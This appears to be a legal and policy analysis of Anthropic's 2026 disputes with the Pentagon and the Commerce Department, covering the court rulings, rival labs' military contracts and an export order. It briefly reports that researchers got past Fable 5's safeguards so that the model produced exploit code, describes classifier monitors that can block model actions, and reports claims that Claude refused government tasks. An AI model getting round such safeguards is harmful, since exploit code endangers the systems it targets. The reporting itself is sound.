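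Congress passed Section 3252 in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malicious software into classified Pentagon networks, according to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The later statute has wider wording. It refers to "any person", which plainly includes an American company, while Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which suggests an enemy. The later statute also covers manipulating a product, which a supplier can do openly. That is harder to say of subverting a product, the term in Section 3252. The courts split partly because of this wording, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted.

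### Why Lin found retaliation

Lin decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its conduct, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the protected conduct was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without that motive, not just that it could have done so for good reasons.

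The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a failed contract negotiation. Lin rejected this, citing two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about public-sector unions, the justices recognised that bargaining with a government can raise matters of great public concern. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) arose after a New York financial regulator pressed insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group. The justices held that a government cannot escape a First Amendment claim by saying that it was only targeting business relationships.

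Lin cited *Vullo* only for that point. She could also have compared the facts, since Hegseth too had told third parties to drop an organisation whose views he disliked. She may not have needed the comparison, because the government had stopped defending the boycott as lawful.

Nobody disputed that the measures would deter an ordinary person. The motive was harder to prove, and Lin's evidence for it is uneven. Her best evidence is Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Officials wrote the memo to justify the designation, so it is difficult to dismiss as political rhetoric.

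She also relied on Trump and Hegseth having accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite. That reading is less convincing, because Trump complained in the same sentence that the company wanted to make the military obey its terms of service, which sounds like a complaint about the contract.

The government insisted that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin answered by citing one of the government's own filings, which said it feared hidden changes to future models regardless of its contractual rights. By that reasoning, signing the contract would not have protected Anthropic. Yet three days before he acted, Hegseth had offered to let the company avoid punishment by signing. A signature would have removed a danger that came from the missing contract term, but if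 the danger came from the company's character, a signature would have done little to reduce it, and the ultimatum makes no sense as a security measure.

### Customer or sovereign

Governments have more freedom to react to speech when they act as employers or customers. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a court weighs a public employee's right to speak against the employer's interest in running an effective service. The Supreme Court extended this test to independent contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). If the test applied to Anthropic, the Pentagon could win by showing that its operational needs outweighed the company's right to speak.

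Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had used sovereign power when it permanently barred a company from every federal agency and told other firms to shun it. She added that officials make a public example of someone to influence everybody else, in this case other labs and defence contractors. She considered this closer to regulating an industry than to managing a supplier.

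The government's lawyer had made this conclusion easier to reach by conceding at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions outside contractual relationships and that the court had to consider the measures as a whole. The Section 3252 designation kept Anthropic out of a defined set of Pentagon systems, which on its own looks much more like a purchasing decision. But the designation looks like part of a punishment when considered together with a boycott and a ban that covered agencies with no military role.

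In case a higher court decided that *Pickering* applied, Lin also analyzed the dispute under it and reached the same result. She accepted that the government has a strong interest in preventing sabotage but found no evidence that it needed measures this broad. When she asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, counsel would not say yes or no. Lin thought this exchange showed what the government's argument would allow, since officials can come to distrust almost any supplier that criticizes them.

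### Notice and a chance to reply

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally has to hear from a person before taking away their liberty or property. An official's insult triggers this right only if the target also loses something to which it had a legal claim. Lawyers call this combination "stigma plus".

Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai Technology on a list of Chinese military companies, which damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts. The appeals court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it. Lin found Anthropic in much the same position. It had a right to compete for government work like everyone else, though not a right to win it.

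Officials can act before hearing from the affected party in a real emergency, such as when a terrorist group might move its money. Lin saw no emergency here. The Pentagon had tested the Claude models it was already using, and it decided when to install new ones, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before any new model could do harm. Earlier notice might also have prevented a mistake. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have told him that this was technically impossible.

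### The boycott and the designation

Lin then applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges cancel agency decisions that exceed the law or lack a reasoned basis. The government admitted that no statute authorised the boycott, but argued that Hegseth's social media post was not an official decision that a court could review. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth, as head of the department, had demanded immediate compliance and could enforce the demand by quietly passing over contractors who ignored it.

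Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictions gave it an "operational veto", which made the company a supply chain risk under Section 3252. Lin held that the statute concerns hidden attacks by an enemy, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. If stubborn bargaining were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the statute would hardly limit the Secretary.

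The paperwork was also defective. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but neither he nor his staff recorded which ones they had considered. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin thought that Hegseth or Congress might have reached a different view with a proper analysis.

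The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, but it told the court that this would not keep Anthropic out of subcontractors' work. Lin replied that Michael had never given that reason, and that ordinary rules already prohibit most subcontracts above $45,000 with suppliers the government has debarred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, and some versions of Claude might qualify. The rules may therefore have left a real gap, but Pentagon officials did not identify it when they made the decision.

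Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael had written his risk assessment after Hegseth announced the result, and his explanation changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March he swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updated models.

### The claims Anthropic lost

Anthropic failed to show that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. It cited a few procurement statutes in passing, but Lin noted that a president who exceeds a statute has not necessarily violated the Constitution. She still stopped agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and because Anthropic had received no hearing. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could impose the same ban on another lab after fair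 notice and without any sign of retaliation.

Anthropic's remaining losses had little practical effect. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, defeated one statutory claim because they had taken only interim steps, but they lost on free speech and due process. Lin cleared a few others, such as the Federal Reserve and the Social Security Administration, because no evidence showed they had taken part. She cancelled the boycott and the Section 3252 designation, but left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

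### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

The appeals court decided the narrower question of whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own information systems, including where contractors used Claude on the department's behalf. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it could. He gave three reasons why the Pentagon could reasonably see a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. And a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as intended.

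Lin had seen no sign of sabotage in either the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the dispute over the operation. Katsas needed only enough evidence to support the Pentagon's judgment that Anthropic might interfere with the military, not a finding that it would.

In discussing built-in restrictions, Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution and quoted Amodei on the model's "identity, character, values, and personality". All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could make a similar case against any of them. The ruling gives a lab another reason to accept an "any lawful use" clause, although signing one would not remove the refusals from its model.

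Much depends on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713. The phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts, although read alone it could cover any supplier that shapes how its product behaves. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threat supported the narrower reading. The majority's reading is more literal but less plausible, because a company that openly declines certain uses is an odd target for a law against sabotage.

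Katsas rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then let the company contest them. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, the underlying determination on 19 March, and the department's decision on its request for reconsideration by 4 June. Lin thought a hearing had to come before the penalty, but Section 4713 expressly allows an agency head to delay notice in urgent cases.

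On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This addresses only part of Lin's finding, because she had concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for airing the contract dispute in public.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government reported that she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, she argued that Anthropic did meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. That is probably an error, since such a finding would have supported the majority.

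Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, and Thayer filed the only one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, but no rival lab filed in its own name.

### What the rulings allow

| | Lin | Katsas and Rao |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Ban across agencies, boycott, Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 exclusion |
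| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk | No, because an open contract dispute is not sabotage by an adversary | The Pentagon had enough support for saying so |
| Whether the process was fair | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
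| What the Pentagon may do | Stop buying Claude and choose another supplier | Also keep Claude out of contractors' work for the department |

Neither court would make the Pentagon buy from Anthropic. The government no longer defends a boycott that extends to contractors' unrelated business, and neither court upheld one. A lab that refuses a demand can therefore expect to lose the contract, but it has a strong legal case if officials tell private companies to stop dealing with it.

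The judges disagree about the in-between case, where the government formally labels a supplier dangerous and makes its contractors act on the label. Katsas and Rao treated this as a choice about the department's own systems, which is close to contractual power. Lin treated it as an exercise of sovereign power, because the label took away Anthropic's right to compete for work and served as a warning to other companies not to resist.

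This reflects a disagreement about how far judges should look past a national security explanation. Just Security, a law and policy site, contrasts two Supreme Court decisions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the justices deferred to the president's security reasons for a travel ban, despite his hostile remarks about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), they rejected an official's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. A case like Anthropic's combines a security claim with signs that the explanation is contrived, so each side can cite one of these decisions.

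Lin followed the census case. Katsas seemed closer to the other approach at the May hearing. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he told Anthropic's lawyer to "forget about all the crazy rhetoric" and consider whether the model was still unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". On that view, the Pentagon may exclude a lab partly for refusals the lab has not yet made.

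Katsas's approach has a sound basis, since officials who say offensive things may still have a good reason to act, and judges know little about running military systems. But if any plausible security reason is enough, a government can punish a critic and supply the reason afterwards. The retaliation test is meant to prevent that by having courts ask what officials would have done without the criticism. Lin's approach fits that purpose better, at least where officials announced the penalty before writing down the risk.

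### How delay helped each side

Anthropic won interim relief from one of two courts. On 26 March, 17 days after the company sued, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure until the court's final decision. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted that Lin's ruling was 43 pages long and the appeals court's was four.

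All three appeals judges, including Henderson, took part in the April order. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the result "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

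Even the accelerated case took 200 days from petition to decision. By then, the deadline for removing Claude from Pentagon systems had passed, and the department had moved most of its AI work to other suppliers. Winning in September would therefore only have restored Anthropic's right to compete for that work. The company would probably also have struggled to recover its losses, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel unlawful orders but not award damages.

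In California, delay helped Anthropic. The government appealed the injunction but did not ask for an emergency order suspending it, and complied for five months. When the government requested a seven-day pause after losing in August, Lin refused because the government had identified no harm from complying during those months. Delay favors whichever side holds the interim order, because the other side has to accept its effects in the meantime and finds it harder every month to argue that the matter is urgent.

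The first few weeks of a dispute are therefore especially important for a lab. In April, the judges called Anthropic's potential loss contained, and its rapid growth since then suggests they were right about the company as a whole. A smaller lab more dependent on defence sales might not survive 200 days of the same exclusion, even if it eventually won.

### The open appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, or before all its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's judgment.

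The full D.C. Circuit rarely rehears cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear Anthropic's. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially since Morse chose them because the court had stepped in. The petition for rehearing was still pending when the article appeared on 20 November.

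The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin gave her final judgment. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling removed the reason for the pause, but it does not bind the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit's judges could uphold Lin without contradicting the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, because her case concerned a narrower statute and much broader penalties. They would find it harder to avoid the disagreement over whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech or for its refusal to sign.

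## The labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon had begun arranging replacements for Anthropic before the dispute reached court. In February 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. News of that deal came out on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited it in a July letter to Hegseth. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement on 27 February, hours after the government cut off Anthropic, according to the Associated Press report *Judge* (Huamani, 2026).

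### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, reproduces the main clauses. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI nonetheless listed three red lines, which rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in "social credit" systems. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified uses of AI, including Anthropic's.

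The contract clauses are looser than the red lines. Under its contract, OpenAI's models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this limit applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate. Warren pointed out that no law forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons.

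OpenAI says later changes to the rules can't widen the gap, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording clearly supports this only for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. The promise about human control has no date, and the surveillance clause mentions "applicable" directives, which a government lawyer could read as those in force at the time.

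OpenAI revised the surveillance terms within days. The original clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that this did not cover the location records, browsing histories and financial data that agencies can buy from brokers. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the rushed announcement of the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and he asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. The wording that OpenAI announced on 2 March rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

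The word "deliberate" still leaves room for data about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements permit this. Even so, the department already buys large commercial datasets, so on OpenAI's reading it accepted a limit stricter than the law. It did so three days after cutting off Anthropic for insisting on such limits. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". That is equally consistent with Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted a say in operations and with Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

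### How OpenAI can enforce its limits

Anthropic had flat prohibitions and no way of seeing whether the military broke them. OpenAI has looser prohibitions and better means of checking.

OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, so the military can't load them onto a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on board. The argument holds for weapons that have to operate without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons elsewhere. OpenAI depends on its other safeguards to prevent that.

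OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack around the model and keeps "full discretion" over it. The stack includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a larger one and may block some of its actions. Engineers with security clearances work alongside military users, and OpenAI says its safety researchers are "in the loop". The company could also terminate the contract if the department violated its terms, but every lab has now seen how the government treated a supplier that wouldn't sign.

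The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The outlet is also suing OpenAI over copyright. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers deploy to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. A section headed "System Oversight" might explain what OpenAI can monitor or stop, but the government redacted all of it. The released xAI and Google papers have no such section, but that means little so far because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

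If the classifiers can block a request during an operation, OpenAI is closer than Anthropic ever was to the private veto Michael objected to. The department could answer that OpenAI has agreed to every lawful use and will block only unlawful ones. But then the safety stack would be enforcing the law, and critics would be right that OpenAI's red lines add little. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, also told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

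The department apparently wanted fewer refusals as well. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of the contract asked for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Pentagon requested this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The evidence is mixed. A document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had accepted that version. A government lawyer confirmed that the version was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

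### Google and the other suppliers

In late April, Google agreed to classified use of its models for "any lawful government purpose". The news came out hours after more than 560 employees published a letter urging the company to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

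Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson replied that the company remains committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight, but did not say who would enforce that commitment.

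In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon still signed a classified deal with Google two months later. Leaving a competition is a much milder refusal than Anthropic's, because it sets no conditions on how the military uses a product it has bought.

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all eight already had authorisation to run on those networks. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model to the public. For unclassified work, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's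 Gemini on the department-wide GenAI.mil platform on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

### A clause for the whole government

Lin's rulings let civilian agencies buy Claude again, but a purchasing rule could have made "any lawful use" a condition of civilian contracts too. In March the General Services Administration circulated a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

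The draft did not require labs to retrain their models. It also let an agency and a contractor agree to change the licence terms for a particular order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have negotiated to restore its limits. But the draft affected even labs without a government contract, because it made the main contractor responsible for the model's supplier. A company reselling Claude to an agency, for example, would have been responsible for Anthropic's usage policy.

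Contractors objected to the March draft. In June GSA proposed a version that limits the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC 2026). The June version was not yet binding, and GSA was taking comments on it until 3 August. Because contractors had objected before the March draft became a standard term, GSA could not answer them by pointing to a rival that had already signed it.

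### What rivals do to the Pentagon's outside option

Suppose Claude is worth 10 units a month to the Pentagon and the best rival model is worth 8. If the Pentagon carries out its threat to exclude Anthropic when no rival is installed, it loses 10 units a month. If the rival is already installed, it loses 2, a fifth as much.

In July 2025, well before it needed alternatives to Anthropic, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI prototype contracts with the same maximum value as Anthropic's. According to The Intercept, those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 10 September 2026, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

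Michael also said that people using Maven, a military system supplied by Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, rather than to the replacement models.

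Warren cited a news report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. Michael instead justified the deals by saying that any single supplier might fall behind the frontier. That is a good reason, and relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute.

The new suppliers may also weaken each other's bargaining positions. OpenAI negotiated when the Pentagon was about to lose the model it used most in classified work, and kept control of its safety systems. Google signed two months later and agreed to adjust its filters on request. Two contracts, neither fully public, are thin evidence of a trend, but later signers would probably get worse terms as the Pentagon's alternatives improve.

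### Why a lab accepts when it would rather nobody did

In a simplified example, two labs compete for military business worth 4 units, and the Pentagon needs at least one of them. If both keep their limits, the Pentagon buys from both on those terms and each earns 2. If both drop their limits, each also earns 2. If only one drops them, it gets all 4. Each lab also counts a loss of 1 for every lab that drops its limits, because the harm is just as bad whichever lab's model causes it.

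| Payoffs (Lab A, Lab B) | B holds firm | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A accepts** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B refuses, A gets 3 by accepting and 2 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 0 by accepting and −1 by refusing. A therefore does better by accepting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both accept and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

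If a lab cares enough about the harm to count a loss above 2 for each lab that accepts, it does better by refusing whatever the other lab does. Anthropic has behaved like such a lab. But the government can raise this threshold by penalizing a lab that refuses alone. For example, with a loss of 2.5 and a penalty of 1, the lab prefers to refuse only if its rival also refuses (2 against 1.5). If its rival accepts, it prefers to accept too (−3 against −3.5).

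Public pledges change the result if breaking them would hurt the lab enough. In the original table, a lab does better to refuse if breaking its pledge would lower its payoff by more than 1 through lost staff and customers. Altman's quick return to negotiations suggests that backlash does hurt a lab, though it led to better wording rather than a refusal.

Repeated dealings can also help labs hold firm. Suppose each lab threatens to accept the terms in every later round if the other accepts once. A lab that gives way then gets 3 now and 0 afterwards, instead of 2 in every round. Holding firm is worth it as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. But the threat only works if the betrayed lab can still bid. A supply chain risk designation stops it from bidding, so the lab that accepted keeps getting 3 each round.

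A law banning the disputed uses would remove the dilemma, because "any lawful use" would then exclude them for every lab, and none could win business by permitting them. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing such limits, although advocates hoped to add some to the annual defence bill.

### Who stood by Anthropic

The real labs faced a harder version of the game because xAI had already signed by Anthropic's deadline, so OpenAI and Google could no longer leave the Pentagon without a supplier by refusing. Fortune (2026) observed that Google could defend its April deal by pointing to the others that had signed and to the legal and business risks of refusing. These match the two pressures in the model, a rival that accepts and a penalty for refusing alone.

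Rivals gave Anthropic some support. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation and asked it to offer every lab the terms OpenAI had received. Altman kept pressing for this after signing. A Pentagon official answered that Anthropic had not wanted a reasonable discussion because of "personal vendettas". Warren later asked Hegseth whether the department had offered other companies terms that it had withheld from Anthropic. If Anthropic could have had the same contract as OpenAI, its refusal was a judgment that the contract's limits were too weak. Otherwise, OpenAI's deal is little evidence of what Anthropic turned down.

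Employees went further than their companies in resisting. On 13 March, OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Google employees who wrote to their chief executive in April asked the company to refuse, but it later told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Employees can make a deal harder for a lab to accept, but in this case their opposition wasn't enough to prevent it.

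Four trade associations also backed Anthropic in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They argued that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, the procurement rules protect no one, and technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk.

Like OpenAI, the associations opposed the penalty for refusing, but none of them proposed that other suppliers turn down the business Anthropic had lost. In the two-lab game, a smaller penalty makes it easier to refuse alone but does not change the reward for accepting alone. The associations filed their brief on 22 April, and nine days later the Pentagon announced its eight new agreements.

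## The export order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic lost some of its customers in the Pentagon dispute, but in June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department led it to withdraw its two most capable models from everyone. Commerce wanted tighter restrictions on Claude, whereas the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to lift them.

### The voluntary framework

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary process for releasing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30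 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

Trump had planned to sign a more ambitious version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the signed order as explicitly barring mandatory government licensing, but the order's wording is weaker. Its section on model releases doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, but another section preserves all of agencies' existing powers, including Commerce's power over exports. The department could therefore still demand a licence under a different law, and it did so ten days later.

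Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards against misuse, including for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

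A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. But according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear that Fable would be the first test of the executive order. Both accounts could be true, because the new process was not due until August and in June there was no agreed way to pass the test.

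### From a request to an order

On Thursday 11 June Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, warned officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

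Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. By the company's account, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things, and it kept its models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

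Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down, and Anthropic left it up until the letter arrived. The accounts differ only on whether Anthropic also refused to fix the flaw. An official who heard Amodei argue that the bypass was too narrow to matter could easily have taken that as a refusal to fix it.

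### How one letter stopped the models worldwide

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, sends is-informed letters in private, and the licence requirements they impose apply immediately, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that the letter in this case had no interagency review.

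Commerce has regularly sent these letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern particular customers. But Lutnick's letter applied to "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's report, which News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

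US export law treats anyone who is not a citizen or permanent resident as a foreign person. That includes a programmer in California on a work visa, and the deemed export rule applies to any controlled technology the programmer receives. To comply, Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship or residence status, which it had no reliable way to check in real time. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough.

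Business customers made the problem harder because many of them use Claude through other software, such as a coding tool or an automated agent that sends requests for a whole team. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a foreign employee's indirect use through such a system could also be a deemed export. Anthropic would have had to identify the individuals using its customers' accounts.

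Anthropic might have built a service for verified Americans if it had been given a few months' notice. It had none, so the only safe course was to switch the models off for everybody. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring them could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Whether using a model is an export

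Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the order had a plausible legal basis, unlike the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. But how plausible that basis is depends on what Commerce was trying to control.

| What Commerce might control | Foreign nationals affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that let someone run a copy | Staff who can reach the weights | The weights stay on the lab's servers, so this would not cover ordinary users |
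| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Users who obtain those outputs | Lutnick named whole models and did not identify any outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Every user | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Lutnick's wording covers any use of the models, and the control on use is the hardest of these to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company does not export software by letting a foreign customer use it over the internet, as long as it transfers no source code or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that BIS still had them on its website.

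In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that Commerce does not already have this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and only the House had passed this one.

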